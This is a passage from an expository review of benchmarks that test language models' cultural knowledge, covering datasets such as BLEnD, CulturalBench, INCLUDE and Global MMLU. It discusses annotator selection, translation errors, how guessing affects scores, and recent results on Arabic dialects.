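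Within those two categories, a few groups get most of the attention. Chakraborty and colleagues looked more closely at papers that dealt with ten groups or fewer. Of the 235 that used language, over half included English and around a third included Chinese. These papers covered 113 languages, but only nine languages appeared 20 times or more. Of the 50 papers that used geography, around half included the United States and India, and all but nine of the 79 places appeared five times or fewer.

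Pawar and colleagues recorded by hand the languages and countries in the benchmarks they surveyed and found a similar pattern. Most studies collect data in English. Chinese, Spanish and German are also common, and Korean, Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili are well represented compared with languages that have similar amounts of data. On a scale of data availability from 0 to 5, Swahili is the only language at level 2 or below that appears in more than seven studies. The studies concentrate on WEIRD nations, East Asia, Indonesia and India. Africa, Central and South America, Eastern Europe and Central Asia get far less coverage, and studies that include them often rely on global surveys or Wikipedia.

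In these counts, Pawar and colleagues assigned every sub-national culture to its country, so a map of their results can't show whether the Indonesian studies reached beyond Java. They also left out areas larger than a country, and they acknowledge both choices.

Researchers often know about the problem. Besides the admissions of narrow coverage mentioned earlier, researchers in 28% of the papers in Zhou and colleagues' sample acknowledged that their categories were too coarse to capture variation within a group. The share of papers with this problem is probably higher, since the 28% includes only those where researchers acknowledged it.

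#### Majority answers

Wu and colleagues go beyond asking which groups a benchmark names and ask whether it allows for differences inside them. They collected 105 text-only benchmarks from 104 papers. Two of them labelled each benchmark independently, and a third settled the disagreements that discussion could not. Eighty benchmarks define groups by region and 61 by language, against 13 for gender, 12 for socioeconomic status, nine for age, eight for religion and seven for ethnicity. (The paper gives the first two figures as 37.9% and 28.9% and describes them as shares of the benchmarks. They are shares of all 211 labels, which makes region and language look less dominant than they are.)

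Wu and colleagues classify 102 of the 105 benchmarks (97.1%) as majority-focused, meaning that they test for the typical pattern in a group. The three exceptions, GlobalOpinionQA, WorldValuesBench and KorNAT, all deal with values and opinions. None of the 19 benchmarks on food and drink allows for variation within a group, nor do any of the 59 on social and political relations, the category that includes the dinner invitation.

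The 97.1% is best read as a description of scoring methods, which were the main basis for Wu and colleagues' classification. Under their strict rule, a benchmark that counts correct answers is majority-focused, while one that measures the distance between two distributions of answers can qualify as diversity-aware. They acknowledge that some of the 102 drew on annotators with different views. A benchmark with several accepted answers per question, or with separate items for separate communities, could handle variation quite well and still be classed as majority-focused. Conversely, the worked example shows that a distribution for a whole country can hide differences between two regions.

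Their more troubling finding is that benchmarks defining groups by gender, religion or socioeconomic status disproportionately test how people perceive those groups, which in practice means stereotypes. Members of a religious minority are therefore more likely to appear in a test as targets of prejudice than as people with their own customs, such as how they decline an invitation.

Wu and colleagues also compare the benchmarks with problems that people found when using language models. In a study by Singapore's media regulator and the organisation Humane Intelligence, 362 experts tested four models across nine Asian countries and recorded 3,222 instances of cultural bias. One model generated the claim that Singapore's Chinatown and Little India had higher crime rates. Only six of the 105 benchmarks cover Singapore, and none of those tests for bias by gender, class or ethnicity.

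Collecting data from more countries wouldn't fix this, because, as *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a dataset can cover much of the world and still focus on the majority in each place. A dataset can also cover many subgroups but only one narrow task. The paper lists Community Alignment, a set of nearly 200,000 comparisons between model responses, made by people in five countries, with samples balanced or analysed by age, gender and ethnicity. It covers few countries, but a tester can use it to check whether older and younger people in the same country prefer different responses.

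### An audit of two general benchmarks

People also judge models by tests that aren't meant to measure cultural awareness. Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) audited two of them in *Whose Facts Count?*. SimpleQA is OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, each meant to have a single indisputable answer. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by having users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

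The auditors scored each item from 0 to 2 on six kinds of cultural narrowness, so that 12 is the worst possible total:

1. the question makes sense only in a Western setting;
2. only English-language sources can confirm the answer;
3. the question demands exactly one answer;
4. it presents individuals as the sole agents;
5. it leaves out the Global South or describes it in colonial terms;
6. it rules out oral and community knowledge.

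SimpleQA's average score was 1.78. Of its questions, 54.8% scored 1, the lowest total that occurred, and 7.1% scored 4 or higher. Questions that ask for a date had the worst average, 2.30.

SimpleQA has 362 questions about the Global South, or 8.4% of the total, but 128 of them concern Colombia, and 117 of those ask when a Colombian municipality was founded. Zahra and colleagues trace the 117 to a single contributor. Without the Colombian questions, the Global South's share falls to 5.4%. A count by country would therefore make Latin America look well represented, even though one person contributed most of its questions. The founding dates also come from Spanish colonial administration and give no information about who lived there earlier.

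For Chatbot Arena, the auditors drew 600 conversations from a public collection. English accounted for 76.3% of the prompts, compared with an estimated 25.9% of the world's internet users. Chinese made up 1.8%, compared with 19.4% of users. If the sample had matched internet users, about 31 of the 600 conversations would have been in Arabic, but only one was. The gap is too large to be an accident of sampling. Its effect on the ranking is less certain, because the collection dates from 2023 and many people whose first language is Arabic or Hindi write to chatbots in English.

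The rubric is much weaker than these counts. Two people independently scored a sample of 52 SimpleQA questions, then discussed their disagreements. The auditors describe the sample as 10% of the data, but it is 1.2%. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Even after the discussion, alpha was only 0.439 for the Western setting, and negative for individual framing (−0.243) and the treatment of the Global South (−0.400). The auditors call agreement acceptable on only two of the six criteria, the demand for exactly one answer and the exclusion of oral knowledge. They used automated rules for most of the scoring. When they had a language model apply the written rubric, its scores matched those rules on 25.0% of questions for oral knowledge and 36.5% for the Western setting.

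The second criterion has a different problem, because every SimpleQA question and every Arena prompt scored 1 on it, even the prompts in Chinese and Spanish, so it can't distinguish among them. It also accounts for most of the gap in the headline comparison. The auditors wrote 50 questions of their own, on subjects such as oral traditions and non-Western mathematics, to show that the rubric can recognise inclusive questions. These averaged 0.64 against SimpleQA's 1.78, and the second criterion accounts for 1.00 of that 1.14-point gap. On the other five criteria, SimpleQA averages 0.78 and the auditors' questions average 0.64, which is a small difference for questions they designed to do well.

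The counts are therefore more trustworthy than the scores. The audit still shows why a tester should check what the items cover and who wrote them before relying on a list of countries.

### Who can speak for a culture

AlKhamissi and colleagues object to treating a few annotators as representatives of a whole group. According to the table in their review, 16 of 21 benchmarks do this. Six treat nations as cultures, and all but one of the 21 rely on sources or people with the biases of online platforms. The table records only whether a fault is present, so it doesn't distinguish slight faults from serious ones. It marks BLEnD as having all three faults, though the reviewers elsewhere praise the benchmark for drawing on communities and for covering differences within countries as well as between them.

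They are right that annotators describe a tradition from their own position within it. A professor who is asked how students should decline invitations will describe the replies professors like to receive. Students know what they actually send, and perhaps what they resent having to send. Neither account is the Korean view, and if an answer key merges them without labels, readers can't recover either one.

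Recruitment largely determines whose culture counts. Many benchmarks take their material from Reddit, X and Wikipedia, which over-represent people who are Western, male, urban and at ease online. Pawar and colleagues recommend adapting the method to local access to technology. In Estonia or Finland, a tester can recruit online and collect local web pages, but in Sudan someone has to talk to people in person. They also warn against small, uniform panels, even for simple questions such as what school cafeterias usually serve. Five annotators from private schools in the capital could all agree and still be wrong about most of the country's schools.

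A tester who can't find enough people in a country may turn to emigrants, who are easier to reach and often speak English. However, emigrants may describe customs as they were when they left. If the product is for emigrants, they are better people to ask than a panel in the home country.

People with a shared background may also interpret the same material differently. In the SimpleQA audit, one coder had grown up in Bangladesh and the other was Bangladeshi, yet they agreed less than chance would predict on two of the six criteria. The criteria may explain this more than the coders do, but matching people by nationality did not make their judgements interchangeable.

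#### Pay, consent and control

Pay affects who takes part. A low rate per item attracts people with spare time and a good internet connection, while unpaid work attracts enthusiasts, whose views of their own traditions may be unusual. The budget for interviews in places with little internet access also has to cover travel and interpreters, which helps explain why so many benchmarks omit these places.

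Getting consent for cultural data takes more than a signed form. People who post on Reddit haven't agreed to define anyone's culture, but a benchmark built from their posts treats them as if they had. Paid annotators can agree to share their own answers, but they can't give permission for the other people whose ceremonies or family stories they describe.

The CARE principles for Indigenous data (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) address this collective side of consent. Under these principles, a people, as well as each individual, should have a say in how others use data about them. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has applied similar ideas to language technology. It gathered recordings of Māori speech from its community to build speech recognition tools, and it licenses the data on terms of guardianship instead of releasing it for anyone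 to use.

Community control conflicts with the habit of publishing benchmarks in full. If a community keeps the items private, outsiders can't inspect the answer key. But keeping items off the web also reduces the risk that they end up in a model's training data, a risk all public benchmarks face. One compromise is for the community to hold the items, run the test itself and publish the method with a few examples.

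### Community-designed and expert-built tests

Some teams involve a community before they write any test items. Bagheri Nezhad discusses two such datasets, both about stereotypes: HESEIA, which researchers designed with schools in Latin America, and SAFARI, which covers sub-Saharan Africa. In his reading, joint design changed which stereotypes, harms and everyday situations the datasets contained. This makes sense, because outside experts can only test for insults and assumptions they have heard of.

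Tests built by experts draw on scholarship. For example, a team of Romanian humanities academics wrote RoCulturaBench, which covers art, science, cooking and sport. Specialists can check facts, keep items consistent and include history that most people have forgotten, but they are less reliable judges of what teenagers consider rude.

The evidence doesn't settle which approach is better. HESEIA and SAFARI show what communities add to tests of stereotypes, but joint design might not improve a test of etiquette as much. Bagheri Nezhad's review cites no trial comparing tests written by experts with tests written by community members for the same culture. The closest evidence comes from DaKultur, a Danish project, which found that machine-translated data were inadequate for judging models' cultural awareness and that data from native speakers worked better. This finding supports involving local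 people, but they could be experts.

Communities also have majorities and powerful members. A workshop at a school gathers the views of those who attend, and a respected elder may speak confidently for people who disagree. Bagheri Nezhad accepts this and asks teams to say whose judgements they used and which disagreements remain. For the dinner invitation, students and professors could reasonably write the situations and grade the drafts separately, while a scholar of Korean politeness checks that the rubric covers the forms of address.

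### When coarse categories are enough

Researchers who use countries or languages as categories have a good reply to these criticisms, which is that finer categories multiply quickly. Dividing each of 50 countries into four regions, three age groups and two sexes gives 1,200 groups, which would require 6,000 annotators at five per group. Without some common unit, researchers also could not compare results between studies or notice that models do badly across all of Central Asia. AlKhamissi and colleagues concede that the nation remains useful for purposes including regulation and some comparisons, as long as testers treat it as one layer among several.

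The reply holds when the item belongs to the coarse unit, as public holidays, school systems and traffic laws belong to the nation in most countries. It also holds when a pilot shows that the groups inside the unit give similar answers, or when the purpose is a rough first look at where models fail badly. For example, country-level sampling is enough to show that a model can't name any common breakfast in Kazakhstan.

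A result for a whole population can't reliably support a claim about a smaller group within it. A random national sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If a minority makes up 5% of the population, the sample contains roughly 50 of its members, and the margin for them is about 14 points. The usual remedy is to recruit extra people from the minority and give each of them less weight in the national figure. With 300 minority respondents, the margin for that group falls to about 6 points. This costs far less than sampling every subgroup, but the tester has to decide in advance which groups matter.

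How people differ should guide the decision about whose culture counts. The models in *Carefully Considering Culture* overstated agreement within countries, but sometimes they formed no coherent consensus at all. A tester can detect these errors only with human data that show where people agree and disagree. In the worked example, a pilot of 30 people in each region would almost certainly have revealed the divide.

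### What to record about the people behind the data

Later users can't correct for a biased panel if they don't know who was on it. Bagheri Nezhad recommends that every benchmark come with an account of who wrote the items, which language varieties they use, whether they are translations, and whether they cover minorities. Wu and colleagues would add the date and social conditions of collection, because customs change. Zahra and colleagues set a useful example by describing their own backgrounds and warning that a different rubric would have produced different findings. For the student's message, a record along these lines would be enough:

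- **The target group:** who the test is meant to represent, why the tester chose that boundary, and whom it leaves out.
- **The people:** how many wrote, answered and checked items, with their ages, roles at the university, regions, languages and years spent abroad. Religion, ethnicity or class belongs here if it could change the answers.
- **Recruitment:** where the tester found them, what they earned, and who declined or could not take part.
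- **Their contributions:** how many items each person wrote, which would have exposed the Colombian founding dates immediately.
- **Their answers:** each person's response, linked to the relevant details about that person, along with any reasons they gave and the rule that turned the responses into a key.
- **Permission:** what they agreed to, who controls the data, and how someone can withdraw.

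Detailed records can identify people. If the panel includes one female professor over sixty from Jeju, her age and region are enough to identify her, so the tester should publish broader categories and keep the full record private, with the panel's consent. For an existing benchmark that lacks this information, Bagheri Nezhad advises making narrower claims. If the only graders were twelve undergraduates at one university in Seoul, the result is evidence about which messages those students would accept, and a professor's opinion of them would need a separate test.

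## Datasets that test cultural knowledge

To test cultural knowledge, researchers ask a model what people in a place usually do, eat, say or celebrate, and check its answers against a key. For the student in Seoul, a question might be what guests usually bring to a professor's home. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes an early dataset, GeoMLAMA, which covers 16 everyday concepts that vary between places and uses crowdworkers' answers from five countries, in each country's own language. Later datasets are far larger. Their makers collect or translate existing exams, use software to extract facts from text, or ask people to write questions.

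### Questions that people write

To build BLEnD, Myung and colleagues asked at least two natives of each country or region to write 10 to 15 questions on each of six subjects: food, sport, family, education, holidays and leisure, and working life. They removed duplicates and questions that made sense in only one country, which left 500 templates, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" Native speakers translated the templates, and the researchers replaced "your country" with the name of the country or region.

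Five people from each place then answered every question, giving up to three short answers each. If someone didn't know, the researchers asked another person, and they gave up on a question only when more than five people had no answer. One or two locals deleted answers from people who had misread the question and merged variants such as "go to bed" and "sleep". The answer key for the snack question therefore lists each snack and how many people named it.

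The dataset has 15,000 short-answer questions covering 16 countries and regions in 13 languages. When Myung and colleagues tested 16 models in 2024, the average score was 79.2% for the United States in English and 12.2% for Ethiopia in Amharic. GPT-4, the best of the models, scored 31.6 points lower on North Korea than on South Korea, although both sets of questions are in Korean. Most of its wrong answers about North Korea reflected a South Korean point of view. The North Korean answer key is less reliable than the others because the researchers could find few annotators and had to relax their rule that annotators must have spent over half their lives there.

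These results have no human score for comparison. The closest substitute is the agreement among annotators, which was modest. On average, 3.16 of the five gave the most popular answer. A model's answer counts as correct even if only one annotator gave it, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that the model gives the most popular answer 80% of the time.

BLEnD also has 37,557 multiple-choice questions, all in English. The correct option is the most popular local answer, and the wrong options are answers from other countries. This makes the questions easier, because a model asked which snack Greek children eat may only have to identify which of four foods is Greek.

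*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used the CulturalTeaming method mentioned earlier to get harder questions. A participant describes something from daily life, such as Singaporeans reserving seats with a packet of tissues. An AI helper turns this into a question with four options, which the participant edits. The participant then tries the question on a model and revises it, with suggestions from the software, until it is harder.

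Chiu and colleagues collected more than 3,000 usable questions. To check them, they recruited five people for each country or region who held its nationality and had lived there before they were 18. These checkers could select several options, say that no option was correct, or say that they didn't know. The researchers kept a question only if at least four of the five agreed on an answer, which left 1,696 questions on 45 countries and regions, all in English. They had some rejected questions checked again. For example, they sent questions about Welsh customs to people living in Wales, because people in England often can't answer them.

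This check is more thorough than BLEnD's because people verified the final questions as well as the answers used to create them. But dropping questions the checkers disagree on also removes customs that vary within a country.

BLEnD and CulturalBench give different results on whether local models do better on questions about their own region. In BLEnD, the Chinese model Qwen1.5 scored highest on China, and the Korean model HyperCLOVA-X beat GPT-4 on North Korea. In CulturalBench, GPT-4o beat Qwen and DeepSeek on East Asia, and it beat France's Mistral on western Europe by 56.2% to 44.6%. The studies tested different models and also used different languages. BLEnD asked its short-answer questions in Chinese and Korean, where a local model's extra training text helps most, while CulturalBench asked everything in English.

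### What guessing does to a score

CulturalBench comes in two formats. In the Easy format, the model picks one of four answers to a question. In the Hard format, it gets the same question four times, each time with a single option, and must label that option true or false. It gets credit only if all four labels are right.

Random guessing would get 25% of Easy questions right, but only 6.25% of Hard questions, because each Hard question requires four correct guesses with a 50% chance each. OpenAI's o1, the best model in the study, scored 89.6% on Easy and 61.4% on Hard. Chiu and colleagues put human performance at 92.4% on both.

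Blind guessing explains little of the gap between o1's scores on the Easy and Hard questions. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, with a chance *g* of guessing right. Its score is *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, so *k* = (score − *g*)/(1 − *g*). For o1, *k* is 86.1% on Easy and 58.8% on Hard, a gap of 27.3 points, compared with 28.2 points between the raw scores.

Models can guess better than chance, as Chiu and colleagues showed. They used software that measures how closely words are related in meaning, and had it pick the option closest to the country's name without using the question. For example, "chopsticks" is close to "China". This method answered 40.4% of the Easy questions correctly. If o1 had guessed this way whenever it couldn't otherwise answer, its corrected Easy score would be 82.6%, still about 24 points above the Hard one.

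Most of o1's fall from 90% to 61% probably comes from the scoring rule, which requires a model to judge all four statements correctly. A model that judges each statement correctly 88.5% of the time, with independent errors, gets all four right 0.885⁴ = 61% of the time. Both scores are roughly what we would expect from a model that is right nearly nine times in ten in either format.

The Hard format is also a slightly different task. A model given only "book" as a way to reserve a seat in Singapore must judge whether "usually" applies, while the people who checked the question saw the tissues and the book side by side. The human figure is therefore a doubtful baseline for the Hard format. It may also be inflated, because if it comes from the same checkers whose votes set the answer key, the rule that four out of five must agree would keep it above 80% almost automatically.

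The format can change which model scores higher. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored higher than the 70-billion version on Easy, 85.2% to 83.2%, but lower on Hard, 51.9% to 54.6%. Testers should compare models within one format and publish the score expected from random guessing next to the results.

Chiu and colleagues also found that models averaged 49.6% on Hard questions with one true option and 20.9% on the 142 questions with several. They conclude that models accept only one correct answer, such as chopsticks, and reject others, such as a spoon. They may be right, but a model that says "false" too often would produce the same pattern. For example, guessing "true" at random a quarter of the time would get 10.5% of the single-answer questions right, but only 3.5% of those with two true options.

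### Exams, collected or translated

Because writing new questions is slow, *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) uses existing multiple-choice exams from 52 countries. Native speakers helped find the exams, which include university entrance papers, medical and legal qualifications, and driving tests. Software extracted the questions and answers, then native speakers checked them against the original documents, corrected mistakes and removed questions that relied on pictures. Including questions from older datasets, the collection contains 197,243 questions in 44 languages.

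Nobody translated these questions, and many have answers that depend on the place. A Greek driving test asks about Greek traffic law, for example. The researchers sorted the exams by how much local knowledge they need:

| Type of exam | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| No local knowledge, such as mathematics | 34.4% |
| Local laws, licences and procedures | 18.8% |
| Local culture and history | 16.4% |
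| Some local context, such as business studies | 30.4% |

The labels apply to whole exams rather than single questions, so a question about the Russian Revolution in a "world history" exam counts as world history wherever the exam comes from.

For most comparisons, Romanou and colleagues used a sample of 22,635 questions. GPT-4o scored between 76% and 79% on it, depending on the prompt, but its scores varied widely within the sample. It got 43.2% on Persian professional exams and more than 66% in subjects such as geography and sociology. A low score on a professional exam might be due to a hard exam as much as to missing local knowledge. History allows a fairer comparison, since many countries examine both their own history and the world's. GPT-4o did better on world history in every language with both kinds of exam except Telugu.

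INCLUDE also shows how much a limit on response length can lower a model's score in some languages. When GPT-4o could write up to 512 tokens instead of 50, its average rose by 3.1 points, but its score rose by 17.2 points in Uzbek and 13.1 in Armenian. In these languages it tended to explain before it answered, and the shorter limit cut it off. A tester who can't read Uzbek might easily mistake the low score for a lack of knowledge about Uzbekistan.

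#### How Global MMLU separates its questions

An alternative to collecting local exams is to translate a well-known test. MMLU has about 14,000 English multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and developers often use translations of it to show how well a model works in other languages. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) improved the translations and examined how much of the test depends on knowing particular cultures.

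The researchers took 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in all, and had at least three people review each one. The reviewers marked whether a correct answer required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect of English. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of its reviewers applied one of these labels. In total, 792 questions (28%) counted as culturally sensitive and 2,058 as neutral. The researchers then applied the same labels to these questions in the other 41 languages.

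Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the culture labels, and nearly three-quarters of the questions on Western culture were about the United States. The questions in one subject, Moral Scenarios, explicitly ask the model to apply American moral standards. A high score on the sensitive questions in Korean is therefore mainly evidence that the model can answer questions about the United States in Korean.

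Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on the whole sample, then separately on its culturally neutral and culturally sensitive questions. Compared with the whole-sample ranking, the neutral questions produced an average of 3.4 rank changes per language, totalling 3.7 places, and the sensitive questions produced 5.7 changes, totalling 7.3 places. Medium-sized models moved most. They conclude that cultural sensitivity significantly affects rankings and recommend reporting the two scores separately.

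The recommendation is sound, but the comparison exaggerates the role of culture. The neutral questions make up 72% of the sample, so the ranking on them would be closer to the overall ranking than the ranking on the sensitive questions, even if the questions had been split at random. The two sets also differ in subject. Humanities make up 55.8% of the sensitive questions and 10.1% of the neutral ones, while science, technology and mathematics make up 2.9% and 45.0%. A model that is weak at mathematics would therefore rank higher on the sensitive questions without knowing any more about culture. Singh and colleagues noticed a related effect in the scores. Models did better on the sensitive questions overall, probably because they do better in the humanities, but the sensitive questions were harder in a smaller version with 200 questions of each kind per language.

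### What translation does to a test

The full version of Global MMLU has 589,764 questions. People translated or corrected at least some of them in 25 languages, while 16 languages have only machine translations. The difference matters because reviewers changed 36.9% of the machine translations they checked.

Poor translation can raise scores as well as lower them. Models generally did better on human translations of the sensitive questions into French, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did considerably better on machine translations into Yoruba. Singh and colleagues suggest that much of the Yoruba text these models were trained on was itself machine-translated, so the machine translations resembled it more closely than the human ones did. If they are right, a machine-translated test overstates how well a model will serve Yoruba speakers.

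DaKultur, the Danish project mentioned earlier, also found machine-translated data inadequate. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) shows what goes wrong in individual questions, using samples from 12 benchmarks used to rank models in Icelandic. Three of the researchers labelled each item as valid, flawed or severely flawed.

| Benchmark | How the Icelandic version was made | Valid items in the sample |
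|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | Machine translation | None of 250 |
| MMLU | Machine translation | Under 10% of 28 |
| ARC (American school science), EuroEval version | Machine translation | 20% of 112 |
| ARC, Miðeind version | Machine translation with some localisation | 55% of 112 |

By contrast, the researchers found no severely flawed items in their sample of WinoGrande, a reasoning test that people had translated and adapted for Iceland. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced both versions of ARC, so the choice of translation software alone doesn't determine the quality of the translation.

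Some of the errors make a question unanswerable. One published item in the EuroEval version of ARC consists of the Icelandic word for "gases" written 399 times. In one question from the reading test Belebele, the correct answer is the country Turkey, but the Icelandic option is the bird. Localisation also causes errors. The Miðeind version of ARC gives most characters Icelandic names, so Louis Pasteur became Louis Guðmundsson in a question about how people benefit from his process for reducing bacteria in milk.

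Even a perfectly translated question may not suit another culture. One ARC question is about why Nevada gets so little rain, which is reasonable to ask an American child but not an Icelandic one. Questions about manners are even harder to translate. An English question about turning down a boss's invitation doesn't specify a level of politeness, but a Korean sentence has to have one, so the translator supplies part of what the test is supposed to measure.

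Ingimundarson and colleagues knew which benchmarks were produced by machines, which may have made them stricter, and they often disagreed about how bad an item was. They also didn't check whether the errors change the ranking of models. If every model fails the same flawed questions, the ranking might stay the same, but the scores would still be wrong, and developers need accurate scores to judge whether a model is good enough for Icelandic users.

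### Facts extracted from text

Software can produce cultural questions much faster than people can. It usually collects text that mentions a group, picks out statements about what the group does, rewrites each one as a general rule, and turns the rule into a question. For example, an online comment that people in the American Midwest call fizzy drinks "pop" becomes the rule "In the Midwest, people call fizzy drinks pop", and then the question "What would a Midwesterner call a fizzy drink?"

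These datasets differ mainly in where their text comes from. According to Myung and colleagues, CANDLE extracts statements about places, religions and occupations from Common Crawl's copies of the web. CultureAtlas covers 193 countries and draws mostly on English Wikipedia, while CultureBank uses English comments from TikTok and Reddit.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CultureScope*, start instead with a list of 140 aspects of culture, from geography to family structure. For each aspect, they run a web search, such as "Celebration of Festivals in Spanish culture", and add material from specialist websites. GPT-4o filters and summarises the pages. A model then writes questions from these summaries. Some ask for a fact, some ask for the meaning behind it, some contain a misleading assumption, and some combine several facts. For Spanish and Chinese culture, this produced about 11,000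 questions in English and a similar number in the local language.

Two annotators per culture inspected a sample and approved at least 97% of the extracted statements and 99% of the questions. These rates are high, but Zhang and colleagues mainly checked whether a statement matched its web page and whether the question and answer followed logically from it. That doesn't establish that Spanish people, for example, recognise themselves in the statement. Some differences in the scores are also hard to explain. On Chinese culture in Chinese, the small model Qwen3-8B got 89.3% and GPT-4o got 77.3%. The gap could reflect familiarity with Chinese websites or knowledge of Chinese life.

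#### The argument that extracted facts are stereotypes

Zhou and colleagues object to this whole method. Their argument relies on indexicality, a linguistics term for how a word or habit points to a social identity. Saying "pop" for soda points to the Midwest because Midwesterners say it. Once people notice this, the association itself becomes cultural knowledge. Americans elsewhere know that Midwesterners say "pop" and can joke about it or imitate it.

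Software that searches for statements about a group finds what people associate with the group, rather than the group's actual habits. A search for statements about Midwesterners, for example, records the beliefs of people who write about them, some of whom may be complaining of culture shock. The linguist William Labov defined stereotypes as the forms of speech that people talk about, so by his definition such statements are stereotypes. Zhou and colleagues conclude that these datasets mainly describe how the writers see the world, and describe the groups only incidentally.

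A test built from such statements will therefore miss habits that nobody remarks on, however common they are. Some of the statements will also be out of date, because people can keep associating a habit with a group after the group has given it up. For example, people still describe Pittsburghers as unpretentious and fond of sport, an image that comes from the city's industrial working class, though many residents now work in hospitals and universities.

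Zhou and colleagues see some use in the datasets, since most associations began with a real habit. But in places they claim that this method can only capture stereotypes, which seems too strong. CultureScope's searches return some official pages, and a government's list of public holidays isn't a stereotype. The searches also return tourist guides, though, and a search for "eating habits in Spanish culture" is likely to find pages that explain Spain to foreigners.

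BLEnD partly tests the argument, because its answer key comes from people describing their own surroundings. When reviewers examined GPT-4's wrong answers, they classed 48% of those about Ethiopia as stereotypical. The model also often answered questions about food in West Java with *seblak*, a famous local dish, whatever the question was. Zhou and colleagues would predict this of a model trained mostly on text about West Java and rarely on text by people living there. The results also show that group members' own answers differ from the stereotype, at least for everyday meals.

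Having members of a culture check the answers doesn't remove stereotypes. One CulturalBench question is about what Singaporeans add to the end of a sentence when exasperated, and the answer is "lah". Five Singaporeans can truthfully confirm this, but it is also a common stereotype of Singaporean English. Their agreement shows that the answer is right, but not that the question tests more than outsiders already know.

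Testers could check whether questions require insider knowledge by giving them to outsiders as well. If people in Canada do as well on the Singapore questions as people in Singapore, the test measures what is widely known about Singapore. BLEnD's question about preschoolers' snacks would probably pass this check, since few Canadians know what Singaporean preschoolers eat. The evidence so far suggests treating extracted facts as candidates and asking members of the group which are true, current and worth testing.

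### Scores of recent models

Several of these tests have become too easy. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a competition for research teams, the best system scored 98.5% on questions from the original BLEnD. GPT-4.1, included for comparison, ranged from 77% on Ethiopia to 97% on the United Kingdom. The top score is weak evidence of how an ordinary chatbot would do, because the leading teams could build their systems around the task and BLEnD has been public since 2024. Still, the questions on well-documented countries no longer distinguish between good models, though those on Ethiopia, Azerbaijan and Assam may still separate general-purpose models.

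CulturalBench-Easy has the same problem, since o1 already scored within three points of the human figure. o1 scored 61% on the Hard format and GPT-4o scored 79% on INCLUDE, which left plenty of room for improvement, but both models are old. Anyone using either dataset on current models should first test two or three of them to see whether the scores still differ.

The clearest differences between 2026 models come from a much smaller test in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee et al., 2026), a paper from the data company Perle AI. Native speakers wrote 70 prompts in Egyptian Arabic and 33 in Iraqi Arabic, about half on culture and half on language. They tried each prompt on a model and revised or dropped it if the model answered perfectly.

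One prompt asks what Iraqis call the 25,000 and 10,000 dinar banknotes. They name them after their colours, red and green. An answer earns 10 points for each name, 8 for explaining where the names come from, and 9 more for staying on the subject and using natural Iraqi dialect. The expert grader then deducts points for each error. Meta's Muse Spark got neither name, offered slang for other sums of money, and attributed the names to inflation after 2003. It earned no points and had 26 deducted, so it scored −26 out of a possible 37, or −70%.

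The table gives the average scores, which are shares of the available points after deductions and not percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Iraqi, culture | Iraqi, language | Egyptian, culture | Egyptian, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.7% | 32.5% | 66.8% | 95.2% |
| Muse Spark | −23.2% | −22.7% | 64.1% | 72.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | −9.4% | −7.9% | 19.3% | 8.4% |

Gemini leads in every column. Its advantage over Grok is too large to depend on a few prompts, but its lead over Muse Spark on Egyptian culture is under three points and means little. Abdoli and colleagues found that their Egyptian graders were more lenient than the Iraqi ones, so the columns for Iraq and Egypt aren't comparable. Only one expert graded each answer, and only 15 prompts cover Iraqi culture. The scores also don't measure how often these models fail on ordinary questions about Iraq, because the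 writers kept prompts that a model had failed.

This test still separates the models because its questions cover things that local people know and seldom explain to foreigners, the model has to produce the answer itself, and it loses points for confidently making things up. Other testers can copy these features. Two other recent datasets also rely on local writers. Global PIQA covers practical common sense in more than 100 language varieties, and OpenAI's IndQA contains expert-written questions in 12 languages about Indian culture.

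### Choosing a dataset

A dataset with many questions may have few about a particular country. CulturalBench has 1,696 questions, but only 41 are about South Korea, so a score of 60% on them has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. BLEnD has 500 short-answer questions on South Korea, in both Korean and English, including 84 on education and 68 on working life. This makes it the better starting point for the developer of the student app in Seoul.

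| What the tester wants to know | Dataset | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model know everyday life in one of 16 places, in the local language? | BLEnD, short-answer version | It accepts answers that only one of five annotators gave |
| How do models compare across many countries, in English? | CulturalBench-Hard | No country has more than 59 questions, and one slip in four judgements loses the point |
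| Does the model know local law, history and professional rules? | INCLUDE | Exams differ in difficulty, and 40% of the questions come from older datasets |
| Does academic knowledge carry over into another language? | Global MMLU, with sensitive and neutral questions reported separately | The sensitive questions are mostly about the United States |
| What might be worth asking about a culture that has no dataset? | CultureScope's method | Members of the culture should check the facts before anyone uses them as a key |
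| Which leading model is best in a particular dialect? | New prompts with expert grading, as in Abdoli and colleagues | It needs at least two graders per answer, and the same standard for every dialect |
| Can the model write the student's message? | None of these | It takes a writing test with Korean readers |

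## Comparing a model's values with survey answers

People in every country disagree about whether more respect for authority would be a good thing, and the share who hold each view varies by country. A model's answer to such a question can't be marked right or wrong, so researchers take questions like this from an international survey, put them to a model, and compare its replies with the answers people gave in each country. The developer of the student app in Seoul might run a test like this to see whether a model's answers lean towards or away from deference.

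*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), whose design is typical of recent work, tests whether naming a country moves a model's answers towards that country's survey answers. It puts 101 World Values Survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, and covers 13 pairings of a country with a survey language, such as Egypt with Arabic and Mexico with Spanish.

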